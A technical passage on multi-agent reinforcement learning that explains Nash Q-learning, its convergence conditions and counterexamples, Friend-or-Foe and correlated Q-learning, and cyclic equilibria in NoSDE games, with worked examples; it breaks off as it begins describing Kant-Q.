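The learner must also compute an equilibrium at every step of play. This takes a few operations for games as small as the one above, but Savani and von Stengel (2006) constructed two-player games in which the number of Lemke–Howson steps grows exponentially with the number of actions. Medhin and colleagues warn that calling Lemke–Howson repeatedly can be slow, and that it may fail with an error on degenerate games, in which ties leave more than one way to continue. Such games are not rare in Nash Q-learning, because if every table starts at zero, all payoffs in every stage game are equal at first. Careful tie-breaking rules prevent the error, but the learners must use the same rules for their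 tables to agree.

Lemke–Howson does not apply to games with three or more players, because a player's expected payoff then involves products of the other players' probabilities, which makes the equilibrium conditions nonlinear.

### The two grid games

Hu and Wellman tested the algorithm on two small games, each played on a three-by-three grid. The two players start in the bottom corners and move one square at a time, up, down, left or right. If both try to enter the same square, they return to where they were, unless the square is a shared goal, which they may enter together. A game ends when either player reaches its goal.

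In the first game, each player's goal is the top corner diagonally opposite its start. The players need to avoid bumping into each other, and many pairs of shortest paths allow this, so the game has many equilibria. Zehfroosh and Tanner note that every equilibrium gives both players their highest possible payoff. Each player therefore has only one equilibrium Q-function, as Hu and Wellman report.

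The second game has a single goal, in the middle of the top row. According to Zöllner's *Reinforcement Learning in Games*, the first player to reach it earns 100 and the other gets nothing, but both earn 100 if they arrive together. If they collide, each player loses 1. A barrier above each starting square makes a move up from there succeed only half the time.

The quickest safe route is to step sideways into the bottom middle square and then go up twice. Only one player can take it, because the players collide if both step sideways at the start. The other player has to try the barrier. If that player gets through on the first try, both arrive on the third move. If not, it falls a move behind and gets nothing. Both players want to be the one who steps sideways, much as both drivers in Chicken want to stay on course.

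Hu and Wellman found three equilibrium Q-functions in this game. Two belong to the equilibria in which one player steps sideways and the other goes up. In the third, according to Zöllner, each player steps sideways with probability 0.97 and goes up with probability 0.03.

A short calculation shows what the three are worth. Take γ = 0.99. A reward of 100 on the third move is then worth 100 × 0.99² = 98.0 at the start, and half a chance of it is worth 49.0. For the mixed equilibrium, let v be each player's value at the start and x the probability of stepping sideways. A collision costs 1 and returns the players to the start. If both go up, both fail with probability 1/4 and also start again. The two actions are therefore worth

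sideways: x(−1 + 0.99v) + (1 − x) × 98.0

up: 49.0 + (1 − x) × 0.25 × 0.99v

In a mixed equilibrium both must equal v, which gives x ≈ 0.97, as Zöllner reports, and v ≈ 49.4.

| Opening moves | First player's value | Second player's value |
|---|---|---|
| First steps sideways, second goes up | 98.0 | 49.0 |
| First goes up, second steps sideways | 49.0 | 98.0 |
| Each steps sideways with probability 0.97 | 49.4 | 49.4 |

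The mixed equilibrium is fair but wasteful. The players collide on about 94% of their attempts and need about 17 moves on average to leave the start. Each is hardly better off than the player who gives way in the other two equilibria.

Both players could do well if the one in front sometimes waited. Zöllner sketches a plan in which the first player always reaches the goal but, in a quarter of games, takes a two-move detour so that the second can catch up. The second player then gets its reward in 75% of games instead of 50%. This plan is not an equilibrium, since the detour only delays the first player's reward. Nash Q-learning looks for policies where no player can gain by changing its own policy alone, and in this game such policies leave a good deal of reward uncollected.

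### How often learning converged

In both games, Hu and Wellman found that the stage games arising during learning violated the conditions of their convergence theorem, but learning still converged consistently in the first game. In the second it sometimes failed, and Zehfroosh and Tanner give the reported convergence rate as 79%. Hu and Wellman concluded that the conditions may not be necessary in practice. Two games on nine squares are weak evidence for that, and the failures occurred in the game with several equilibrium Q-functions, where the choice of equilibrium changes the values entered in the tables. For example, when the players collide at the start of the second game, the first player's new estimate is about 96 if the selected equilibrium favours that player and about 48 if it favours the other.

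Hu and Wellman also compared the policies that players had learned by the end of training with Nash Q-learning and with single-agent Q-learning. Pairs of Nash Q-learners were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path than pairs of single-agent learners. Both players also did better when only one of them used Nash Q-learning than when neither used it. This second result matters because the equilibrium calculation assumes that the other player will also play its part of the equilibrium, which a single-agent learner is not designed to do.

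Nash Q-learners see the other player's actions and rewards, while the single-agent learners use neither, so some of Nash Q-learning's advantage may come from this extra information and not from the equilibrium calculation. Testing a learner with joint-action tables and a simpler rule for predicting the other player would have helped to separate the two effects.

Hu and Wellman also built an online version that increasingly uses what it has learned while still exploring, and they report that this improved performance.

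### Delayed Nash Q-learning

The 2003 theorem applies only in the limit and gives no bound on the amount of play required. Zehfroosh and Tanner changed the algorithm to get such a bound. Their version, Delayed Nash Q-learning, builds on a single-player method called delayed Q-learning and differs from Nash Q-learning in three ways.

Every entry starts at the highest total a player could earn, which is 1/(1 − γ) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The players always follow an equilibrium of the current stage game. They don't need to explore at random, because rarely tried actions still have inflated values and so look attractive.

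The learner also checks whether to change the entry only after it has seen a joint action m times in a state. It then averages the m new estimates. If the average is at least 2ε₁ below the current entry, where ε₁ is a small threshold, the entry drops to the average plus ε₁. Otherwise the entry stays the same. The added ε₁ is meant to keep sampling noise from pushing the entry below the true value.

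Entries can therefore only go down, and each drop is at least ε₁. Since no entry can fall below zero, the number of drops is limited, and this is what makes it possible to bound the total amount of learning. Zehfroosh and Tanner proved that, with high probability, each player's expected total is at most 4ε below its equilibrium value on all but roughly

|S| |A₁| |A₂| / (ε⁴ (1 − γ)⁸)

steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, where |A₁| and |A₂| are the players' numbers of actions. The bound is finite but very large. Halving ε multiplies it by 16, and moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by a hundred million.

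The guarantee needs the same assumption as Nash Q-learning's theorem. Every stage game that comes up during learning must have an equilibrium that either gives all players their highest possible payoff or is a saddle point, meaning that a player is never hurt when the other deviates.

Zehfroosh and Tanner then ran the algorithm 50 times on each of the two grid games. It reached an equilibrium every time, after an average of 445,640 steps in the first game and 485,460 in the second. If the true success rate in the second game had been 79%, the chance of 50 successes in a row would have been less than one in 100,000, so the improvement was almost certainly not due to chance.

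However, the theorem does not explain it, because none of the second game's equilibria meets the assumption, as Zehfroosh and Tanner acknowledge. The runs also used m = 50 samples per update. If the 0.06 listed among their settings is the threshold ε₁, their formula requires more than 80,000 for 95% confidence, and if it is the target accuracy ε, the formula requires even more.

Zehfroosh and Tanner also used a slightly different game, with γ set to 0.8 and no penalty for collisions. In the version with γ = 0.99, a player who should give way but instead causes one collision loses only about 3% of its expected total, even with the penalty. With γ = 0.8 it loses 20%, because it has to wait another move for its reward. This larger gap makes it much easier for a learner to tell the right action from the wrong one, so some of the improvement from 79% to 100% may be due to the new settings.

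## When does Nash Q-learning converge?

Minimax-Q converges because the minimax value of a stage game never changes by more than the largest change in the game's payoffs. In a general-sum stage game, the equilibrium payoff can change by much more than that. Hu and Wellman therefore proved convergence only under conditions that rule this out.

### The 2003 theorem

The theorem uses two definitions. Both concern a joint strategy, meaning one action or mixture of actions for each player of a stage game.

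- A global optimal point gives every player the highest payoff that this player can get anywhere in the game. It is automatically a Nash equilibrium, since nobody can improve on their maximum.
- A saddle point is a Nash equilibrium with an extra property. If a player keeps to its part and any of the others deviate, that player gets at least as much as before.

The Stag Hunt has one of each. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone.

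| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Hunting stag together is a global optimal point. Hunting hare together is a saddle point, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other player does.

The theorem says that the tables of Nash Q-learning converge with probability 1 to equilibrium Q-functions if three conditions hold:

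1. The players try every joint action in every state infinitely often.
2. The step sizes meet the same requirements as in single-player Q-learning.
3. Either every stage game that arises during learning has a global optimal point and every update uses the payoffs there, or every such stage game has a saddle point and every update uses the payoffs there.

The third condition requires learners to use the same kind of equilibrium, either a global optimal point or a saddle point, in every state and throughout learning. In the Stag Hunt, switching between the two would change both players' payoffs by 1 even if the tables stayed the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that learning can diverge if the players base their updates on different equilibria.

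Even players with identical rewards need a rule for choosing among equilibria. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) points out that equilibria of identical-interest games can have different values, so value iteration may not be a contraction.

### Why each condition restores the contraction

We want to show that if the corresponding entries of two versions of the same stage game differ by at most D, then each player's equilibrium payoff also differs by at most D.

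At a global optimal point, player i's payoff is the largest entry in its table. If no entry changes by more than D, the maximum also changes by at most D.

For saddle points, let x be a saddle point of the first game and y a saddle point of the second. Write uᵢ and u′ᵢ for player i's expected payoffs in the two games, and (yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) for the joint strategy in which player i follows y and everyone else follows x. Then

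uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ), because x is a Nash equilibrium of the first game

uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≥ u′ᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − D, because the entries differ by at most D

u′ᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − D ≥ u′ᵢ(y) − D, because y is a saddle point of the second game

So player i's payoff in the first game is at most D below its payoff in the second. Swapping the games gives the opposite bound. Zehfroosh and Tanner use a similar argument for Delayed Nash Q-learning. *Model and Reinforcement Learning for Markov Games with Risk Preferences* (2019) uses the same property of the stage games for players who care about risk as well as average reward.

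With D = 0, the argument also shows that all saddle points of a single game give the same payoffs, so learners who agree to use saddle points don't need to agree on which one.

The rest of the proof is the same as for minimax-Q.

A player's payoff at a saddle point is also its minimax value. The player can guarantee that payoff by playing its saddle-point strategy, and it cannot guarantee more because the others may play theirs. Under either version of the third condition, each player could therefore compute its equilibrium payoff from its own table, as a maximum in one version and a minimax value in the other.

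### The gap in the first proof

In 1998, Hu and Wellman assumed only that each stage game had an equilibrium of one kind or the other, and the kind could vary from game to game. Michael Bowling gave a counterexample to the lemma that the update is a contraction under this assumption in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

His example has two states that matter. In the first, the players have no real choice, receive nothing and move to the second. There each player picks one of two actions, collects a reward, and the game is over. The example depends on a small number ε, here set to 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Consider two sets of Q-values for the second state:

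| Joint action | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Both play action 1 | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| First plays 1, second plays 2 | 0.9, 1.0 | 0.8, 1.1 |
| First plays 2, second plays 1 | 1.0, 0.9 | 1.1, 0.8 |
| Both play action 2 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.9 |

Every entry in A differs from its counterpart in B by 0.1. In A, action 1 is better for each player whatever the other does, so each player gets 1.1 in the only equilibrium. In B, action 2 is always better, and each gets 0.9 in the only equilibrium.

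If the entry for the first state is 0.90 in A and 0.81 in B, the two Q-functions are 0.1 apart overall. One update replaces these entries with 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The Q-functions are now 0.18 apart, whereas a contraction by γ would leave them at most 0.09 apart. If B holds the true rewards, it is also the correct Q-function, and the update has moved A's entry for the first state further from the correct value of 0.81.

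Both stage games satisfied the 1998 assumption. The equilibrium in A is a global optimal point, and the equilibrium in B is a saddle point, since a player who keeps to action 2 gains if the other switches to action 1. The proof had overlooked the comparison between a game with a global optimal point and a game with a saddle point. Bowling repaired the lemma by requiring all the stage games to be of the same kind, and the 2003 theorem includes this stricter requirement.

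The example refutes the lemma, but the algorithm still converges in this game. The entries for the second state are averages of rewards that the players receive, so they converge to the true rewards whatever equilibrium the players compute. The entry for the first state then converges too.

### A tiny change that moves the payoff by 1

In Bowling's example, the equilibrium payoff changes twice as much as the entries do. A discount factor below 1/2 would still make that particular update a contraction. But the ratio can be as large as we like, as a similar game shows:

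| | Second plays action 1 | Second plays action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **First plays action 1** | 1, 1 | −d, 1 + d |
| **First plays action 2** | 1 + d, −d | 0, 0 |

Suppose that d = 0.01. If the opponent plays action 1, a player gets 1.01 from action 2 and 1 from action 1. If the opponent plays action 2, the player gets 0 from action 2 and −0.01 from action 1. Action 2 is better in both cases, so both players choose it and get 0.

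If d = −0.01 instead, both comparisons reverse, so action 1 is always better and both players get 1. This change in d moves no entry by more than 0.02, but it moves the equilibrium payoff by 1. For the discounted change in payoff to be smaller than the change in the entries, γ would have to be below 0.02, and it would have to be smaller still if d were closer to zero.

Each version of the game has only one equilibrium, so a better way of choosing among equilibria cannot help. At d = 0, a player's action does not affect its own payoff, so every pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium, with payoffs anywhere from 0 to 1.

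The jump also makes learning slow when d is small but not zero. Learners have to estimate d to within 0.01 before they know which equilibrium is correct. If a single reward typically varies by about 1, this takes on the order of 10,000 visits to each relevant entry. Until then, the values they pass back to earlier states may be wrong by 1.

### Friend-or-Foe Q-learning

If the equilibrium payoff is always a maximum or a minimax value, computing a Nash equilibrium is unnecessary. Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, based an algorithm on this. Each learner keeps only its own table, and someone tells it in advance whether the other player is a friend or a foe. Its update is the usual one, with one of two values for the next state:

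friend: the largest entry of Qᵢ(s′, a) over all joint actions a

foe: the minimax value of player i's own table at s′

Shoham, Powers and Grenager describe Friend-Q and Foe-Q as two separate algorithms. Friend-Q resembles ordinary Q-learning with joint actions in place of single actions, as if the other player would always help. Foe-Q is minimax-Q applied to the learner's own rewards, regardless of the other player's rewards. In games with more players, the learner can treat some as friends and others as foes.

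Unlike Nash Q-learning, friend-or-foe Q-learning does not require a learner to see the other players' rewards, though the learner must still see their actions. It also does not need the Lemke–Howson algorithm, because the friend update only takes a maximum and the foe update solves one linear program.

Friend-Q and Foe-Q converge in every game if the exploration and step-size conditions hold, because a maximum or minimax value never changes by more than the largest change in the table. This gives another way to understand the 2003 theorem. If every stage game has a global optimal point and Nash Q-learning uses it, the algorithm makes the same updates as Friend-Q, so its tables converge. The inequalities that define a global optimal point still hold in the limit, so the limiting stage games also have such points and the limiting tables are equilibrium Q-functions. The same reasoning applies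 to saddle points and Foe-Q. The friend and foe updates converge without the theorem's third condition, which guarantees that the final values belong to an equilibrium.

In Chicken, where the convergence condition fails, the players don't reach an equilibrium whether they treat each other as friends or as foes. If they treat each other as friends, each stays on course, expecting the other to leave the road and let them get 7, and they crash. If they treat each other as foes, each leaves the road, because leaving guarantees at least 2 while staying could yield 0. Both then get 6, but either could have got 7 by staying.

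Wrongly assuming that the other player is a foe is safer than wrongly assuming it is a friend. A foe learner's policy earns at least its learned value against any opponent, whereas a friend learner's policy has no such guarantee. In the Stag Hunt, two friend learners get 4 each and two foe learners get 3 each, and both outcomes are equilibria. A friend learner paired with a foe learner hunts stag alone and gets nothing.

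Two Friend-Q learners can fail to coordinate when there are several best joint actions, even if each correctly labels the other a friend. In Hu and Wellman's first grid game, many pairs of shortest paths give both players their highest payoff. Learners with the correct values can still both step into the bottom middle square on the first move, because that move begins some optimal pair of paths for each of them.

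### Are the conditions ever met?

Shoham, Powers and Grenager call the convergence results for Nash Q-learning "quite awkward". The algorithm was meant for general-sum games, but the theorem requires a saddle point or a global optimal point, so the games it covers closely resemble two easier kinds. Zero-sum games always have a saddle point, and games in which all players receive the same reward always have a global optimal point. Other games can also meet these conditions, but the three researchers found it hard to think of natural examples.

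They also object that the conditions apply to all the intermediate tables. They think a game is "extremely unlikely" to satisfy these conditions, and they note that it is hard to check beforehand whether it will.

A rough calculation suggests that the convergence conditions are restrictive. Suppose the payoffs in a game with two players and two actions each are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. The game has a global optimal point if both players' highest payoffs fall in the same cell, which has probability 1/4. A cell is a saddle point if each player would get less by deviating and more if the other player deviated. This has probability 1/6 for each player, so 1/36 for the cell and 1/9 for the whole game. (Mixed saddle points have probability zero.) The chance that ten independent stage games all have a global optimal point is about one in a million. Real stage games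 are not random draws, and players with largely shared interests would meet the conditions much more often, but the conditions are clearly hard to meet when interests partly conflict.

The intermediate tables can break the conditions even if the final ones satisfy them. Take a stage game with these true payoffs:

| | Second plays left | Second plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **First plays top** | 10, 10 | 8, 2 |
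| **First plays bottom** | 2, 8 | 0, 0 |

Top-left is best for both players. Suppose that the tables start at zero, the step size is 0.1, and the players try top-right and then bottom-left. The first and second players' estimates are now 0.8 and 0.2 for top-right, 0.2 and 0.8 for bottom-left, and zero elsewhere. The first player's highest entry is at top-right and the second's is at bottom-left, so there is no global optimal point. There is no saddle point either, so the estimates violate both conditions after only two updates, even though the game is very easy.

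Violations like this one are harmless if they eventually stop, because the theorem allows any starting Q-tables. The proof would also work if the selected equilibrium in each stage game eventually settled on one pair of pure strategies. The updates would then calculate the value of a fixed policy, which is a contraction in any game. Convergence is at risk when the selected equilibrium keeps changing.

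This may explain the grid-game results that Hu and Wellman used to respond to criticism that their conditions were too strict. Both games violated the conditions during learning, but learning failed only in the second game, which has three equilibrium Q-functions, and it did not always fail there.

Later researchers have mostly kept the assumption. *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024) calls it classical and uses it for its version of Nash Q-learning. Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning*, use a similar assumption for learners who receive advice on which actions to take. They concede that it is strong, but say it is needed for the proof and not for convergence in practice. Their view is reasonable given the evidence from games that researchers have tried, but it helps little with a new game, because nobody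 can tell in advance whether that game will behave like the first grid game or the second.

### Convergence without a contraction

A theorem in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces these conditions with a weaker one for games that end after at most H steps. Each player has a goal, such as reaching a target without colliding, and receives a reward only at the end, based on whether it met that goal. Each state includes the number of steps taken and any history relevant to the goals.

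The theorem assumes a fixed equilibrium selector, a rule that picks one Nash equilibrium for every possible stage game at every state. Given the selector, backward induction defines a unique correct Q-function. The final payoffs determine the stage games at the last step, and the selector picks an equilibrium in each. The payoffs of these equilibria then determine the stage games one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

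The main condition is that the selected payoff must be continuous at each of these correct stage games, which means that if the estimated payoffs approach the correct ones, the payoffs of the selected equilibrium must also approach their correct values. The tables must also start between 0 and 1, the range of the final payoffs, and the step sizes must meet the usual requirements at every state that play can reach.

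The proof then works backwards:

1. At the last step, each entry is a running average of final payoffs with the correct mean, so it converges to the correct value.
2. By continuity, the selected equilibrium payoffs at the last step converge too.
3. One step earlier, each entry averages samples whose error from using estimated values is disappearing, so it also converges.
4. The same reasoning applies to the step before that, until it reaches the start.

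Bowling's example converges for this reason. An error may double, or grow fiftyfold, as it passes from one step to the step before, but it still goes to zero in the limit because the later error does and there are only finitely many steps. This argument doesn't apply to an endless game, which has no last step to start from. A designer can cut a discounted game off after H steps, with a loss that shrinks in proportion to γᴴ, but the resulting policies depend on the step number.

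Adalat and colleagues also prove that the exploitability of the learned policies goes to zero. The policies need not converge, because if a stage game has several equilibria with the same payoffs, the selector may keep switching between them without affecting this result.

Continuity is guaranteed whenever all the equilibria of a correct stage game have the same payoffs, as in a zero-sum game or a game with only one equilibrium. The game with d = 0.01 therefore qualifies, no matter how slowly the players learn it. The theorem doesn't restrict the intermediate stage games, which greatly weakens Shoham, Powers and Grenager's objection. But the condition is still hard to check in advance, because the correct stage games have to be learned. The theorem also doesn't bound how long learning takes.

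### When continuity fails

The selector can itself cause a failure. In their experiments, Adalat and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the highest total payoff and break ties in favour of the one whose worse-off player gets more. Suppose that Hu and Wellman's second grid game has no discounting and three moves left, with both players still at the start. If one player steps sideways and the other tries the barrier, the player who steps sideways expects 100 and the other expects 50. There are two such equilibria, one favouring each player, and both have a total of 150 and a minimum of 50. The choice between them therefore depends on random errors in the estimates, and each player's selected payoff keeps jumping between 50 and 100. A selector that always takes player 1's preferred equilibrium has no tie to break in this state, so small changes in the estimates change the selected payoffs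 only slightly. However, this selector is unfair to player 2, and both players have to agree to use it.

No selector can make the equilibrium payoff of the 2-by-2 game continuous at d = 0. The only equilibrium payoff is 0 for every slightly positive d and 1 for every slightly negative d, so whatever payoff the selector picks at d = 0, the payoff jumps on at least one side.

This can stop learning from converging. Suppose that this game is the second step of a two-step game, and that whenever the players' actions differ, a coin toss sets d to 0.01 or −0.01, so its true average is zero. With step sizes of 1/k, the players' two estimates of d, one for each way their actions can differ, are running averages of coin tosses. Such averages change sign infinitely often, but they stay on one side of zero for longer and longer stretches. While both estimates are positive, the players pass a value of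 0 back to the first step, and while both are negative, they pass back a value of 1. The first step's entry averages all the values passed back so far, so it drifts towards 0, then towards 1, and never converges.

The policies can also be wrong. Suppose the first player starts by choosing between taking a sure payoff of 0.5 and continuing to the second step. After a long stretch of 1s, its learned policy is to continue. When the estimates change sign, the learned actions at the second step earn nothing, but the player's first-step estimate for continuing takes many more rounds to fall below 0.5. Until it does, the exploitability is 0.5, and this keeps happening however long the players train.

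Ties this exact are unusual in games with arbitrary payoffs, but symmetric games such as the second grid game produce them naturally.

Adalat and colleagues' own experiments do little to test the theorem. They tried Nash Q-learning on eight games, and it finished on only one, a Stag Hunt repeated for 20 rounds. On the other seven, it was still running when they stopped it after 96 hours. In the Stag Hunt, the players succeeded if they hunted stag together twice in a row and then matched each other's choice in every remaining round. A version of Nash Q-learning that learns several times from each observed step succeeded in essentially every test episode, and a search for profitable deviations found none. But both players received the same reward in this game, so if their tables start out equal, they stay equal. Every stage game then has a global optimal point, which already satisfies the main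 condition of the 2003 theorem.

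## Can Q-values alone identify an equilibrium of a general-sum game?

*Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) proves that in some general-sum games, the Q-values of the equilibrium do not determine how the players should act. So even if Nash Q-learning converged to exactly the right Q-values, a learner might not be able to find the equilibrium from them alone.

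### A game with no deterministic equilibrium

The games in their proof are tiny. There are two players and two states. Only player 1 has a choice in state 1, only player 2 has a choice in state 2, and neither has more than two actions. Every action leads to a definite next state. None of these games has an equilibrium in deterministic stationary policies, so Zinkevich and colleagues call them NoSDE games (pronounced "nasty"), for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium". Their example has γ = 3/4 and these rewards:

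| Choice | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps in state 1** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Player 1 sends in state 1** | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **Player 2 keeps in state 2** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Player 2 sends in state 2** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If player 2 always keeps, player 1 should send, because collecting 3 in every later step is worth 9 and keeping forever is worth only 4. But if player 1 always sends, player 2 should send too, because going back to collect another 3 is worth 5.14 and keeping is worth 4. Player 1 then earns nothing by sending, so it should keep. Once player 1 keeps, player 2 should also keep, and then player 1 should send again.

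NoSDE games have no deterministic stationary equilibrium, but Fink's theorem guarantees a stationary equilibrium, so it must be mixed. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that every NoSDE game has exactly one stationary equilibrium. They found the need for randomness surprising, because the players never move simultaneously and have nothing to hide from each other.

To find the equilibrium, write V₁(2) for player 1's value in state 2. Keeping forever in state 1 is worth 4 to player 1. It will only mix if sending is worth the same, so 0.75 × V₁(2) = 4 and V₁(2) = 16/3. In state 2, player 1 can expect 3 + 0.75 × 16/3 = 7 if player 2 keeps and 0.75 × 4 = 3 if player 2 sends. If player 2 sends with probability q, then

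3q + 7(1 − q) = 16/3, so q = 5/12

The same calculation for player 2's incentives shows that player 1 sends with probability 2/3.

### Two games with the same Q-values

The equilibrium Q-values of this game are:

| | Player 1's Q-value | Player 2's Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps in state 1** | 4 | 4 |
| **Player 1 sends in state 1** | 4 | 6 |
| **Player 2 keeps in state 2** | 7 | 4 |
| **Player 2 sends in state 2** | 3 | 4 |

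*Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2005) changes two of the rewards. Player 1 now gets x for sending in state 1, and 3 + x when player 2 keeps in state 2. For any x between −1 and 7/4, the game still has no deterministic stationary equilibrium.

Keeping in state 1 is still worth 4 to player 1, so sending must be too. This requires x + 0.75 × V₁(2) = 4, which gives V₁(2) = 16/3 − 4x/3. When player 2 keeps, player 1's Q-value is 3 + x + 0.75 × V₁(2), and x cancels to leave 7. The other entries in the table don't change either. But player 2's probability of sending must now satisfy

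3q + 7(1 − q) = 16/3 − 4x/3, so q = (5 + 4x)/12

This is 5/12 when x = 0 and 3/4 when x = 1. A rule that uses only the Q-values must give the same answer for both games, so it is wrong in at least one. If it gives 5/12, for example, player 1 can gain about 0.54 in the game with x = 1 by always sending. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that for every NoSDE game there is another game with the same Q-values but a different equilibrium.

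The ambiguity arises because both of player 2's actions in state 2 are worth 4 to it, so every mixture of them is an equilibrium of that stage game. The correct mixture makes player 1 indifferent in state 1, and finding it requires V₁(2), which the Q-values don't determine. In a zero-sum game, Q-values do determine state values, because a state's value is the minimax value of its stage game. Zinkevich and colleagues suggest that an algorithm might avoid the problem by storing state values alongside Q-values, but they knew of none that did. Storing state values would work in this example, since V₁(2) = 16/3 gives q = 5/12.

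### Cyclic equilibria

If value iteration starts from zero in the game with x = 0, it selects these actions:

| Round | Player 1 in state 1 | Player 2 in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps | keeps |
| 2 | sends | keeps |
| 3 | sends | sends |
| 4 | keeps | sends |
| 5 | keeps | keeps |

Round 6 selects the same actions as round 1, and the pattern repeats forever. There are no ties, so each stage game has only one equilibrium and the equilibrium selector makes no difference. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that no selector makes value iteration converge to the equilibrium values here. They also proved that value iteration with the selector that maximises the players' total payoff fails to converge to them in every NoSDE game, from every starting point.

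"Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games" proposes using value iteration to find cyclic equilibria instead of stationary ones. A cyclic policy is a finite list of stationary policies that the players use in rotation. It is a cyclic equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating at any point in the rotation. The players need a shared clock to know which policy is next.

Each round of value iteration computes a policy using the previous round's values for what happens next, so the players must use the policies in the reverse of the order in which they were computed. In the example, both players keep, then only player 2 sends, then both send, then only player 1 sends, then both keep, and the sequence repeats. Play soon settles into a five-step loop in which player 1 receives a total reward of 9 and player 2 receives 6. Both players do better than in the stationary equilibrium, averaging 1.8 and 1.2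 per step instead of 1.21 and 1.13.

With the total-payoff selector, value iteration finds a cyclic correlated equilibrium in every NoSDE game. For other games, Zinkevich and colleagues give a test for an approximate equilibrium. If values k rounds apart differ by at most ε, the last k policies form a cyclic policy from which no player can gain more than γε/(1 − γᵏ) by deviating at any stage. Because values are bounded, a near-repetition must eventually occur, but nobody had a useful limit on how long it takes or how long the cycle is.

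Cycles can be very long. The slides *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2006), which share the paper's title, describe a game in which two players take turns until one quits. If A quits, A gets 1 and B loses 2. If B quits, A gets 2 and B loses 1. The cycle has 4 policies when γ = 2/3, 8 when γ = 0.9, and 693,149 when γ = 0.999999. A will wait for B to quit as long as a delayed 2 is worth more than an immediate 1, which is roughly 693,000 steps when γ = 0.999999.

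Game theorists already knew of cyclic equilibria. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (1997), in *Cyclic Markov Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, describe a three-player game whose only equilibria are cyclic. Fink's theorem guarantees that every discounted game has a stationary equilibrium, so the reason to accept a cyclic one in those games is that value iteration can find it.

Zinkevich and colleagues also tested value iteration on random games with γ = 0.75, deterministic transitions, and rewards between 0 and 99. They first generated games in which the players take turns, with two to five states and up to ten actions. Value iteration usually reached a stationary equilibrium. Of the games where it didn't, 48% had no deterministic stationary equilibrium, and the rest had one that value iteration failed to find. Value iteration reached a cycle of at most 100 policies in 99.99% of the games.

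The experiments on games with simultaneous moves used eight ways of computing the stage-game values. The games were small, with ten states and three actions per player. In 26% of them, none of the eight methods reached a stationary equilibrium, whereas the total-payoff selector reached a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

### Correlated Q-learning

In 2003, Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall proposed correlated Q-learning, which is Nash Q-learning with a correlated equilibrium in each stage game. A linear program replaces the Lemke–Howson algorithm, and it works for any number of players. Since a stage game usually has many correlated equilibria, they offered four rules for choosing one:

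- utilitarian: maximise the players' total payoff;
- egalitarian: maximise the payoff of the worst-off player;
- plutocratic: maximise the payoff of the best-off player;
- dictatorial: maximise the payoff of one particular player.

In Chicken, the utilitarian and egalitarian rules give the same equilibrium. With probability 1/2 both drivers leave, and each of the two outcomes where only one stays has probability 1/4. Each driver expects 5.25, slightly more than with the mediator described earlier. The dictatorial rule gives its favoured driver 7 and the other 2. The plutocratic rule also gives one driver 7, but the learners need a tie-break to agree on which one. The plutocratic and dictatorial rules had other names in 2003.

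Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005) report in *Correlated Q-Learning* that the algorithm learned correlated equilibrium policies on a standard set of test games. They also prove that some variants converge in zero-sum games and in games where the players' interests coincide.

Correlation does not remove these obstacles in other games. When only one player has a choice in a state, there is nothing to coordinate, so correlated and Nash equilibria are the same and the impossibility result covers both. The equilibrium payoff can also still jump, as in the two-by-two game where changing d from 0.01 to −0.01 moves the payoff by 1. In that game, each player has a strictly better action whether d is positive or negative, so the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium.

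### Storing the mixture outside the Q-table

The impossibility result applies to rules that compute a policy from the current Q-values alone. Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2020), in *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, use a method that also depends on past Q-values. In each state, every player runs a no-regret algorithm, which adjusts the action probabilities so that the player's average payoff approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. The Q-values serve as the payoffs, and the Q-update averages them using the current action probabilities instead of solving a stage game. Two games with the same final Q-values can still lead to different policies if their earlier Q-values differed.

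Six no-regret algorithms were tested on the NoSDE game above. With all six, the average Q-values approached the correct ones. The average policies also converged, but only two algorithms gave player 1 the correct sending probability of 2/3. The other four learned the right Q-values but the wrong policy, which the 2005 theorem shows is possible.

One of the two successful algorithms was new. The other, optimistic multiplicative weights, gives extra weight to the latest payoff. The current policy still cycled under the standard version, which counts that payoff twice, but counting it three or more times stopped the cycling. Kash and colleagues have no convergence theorem for Markov games, and during training each player knew the other's current policy. Their experiment shows that a stationary equilibrium of a NoSDE game can be learned, at least with full information.

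### Kant-Q: a different kind of equilibrium

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) avoids the problem by replacing the Nash equilibrium with a simple Kantian equilibrium, a deterministic policy that every player would most like everyone to follow. The algorithm is for symmetric games, where all players have the same actions and swapping the players only swaps their rewards.

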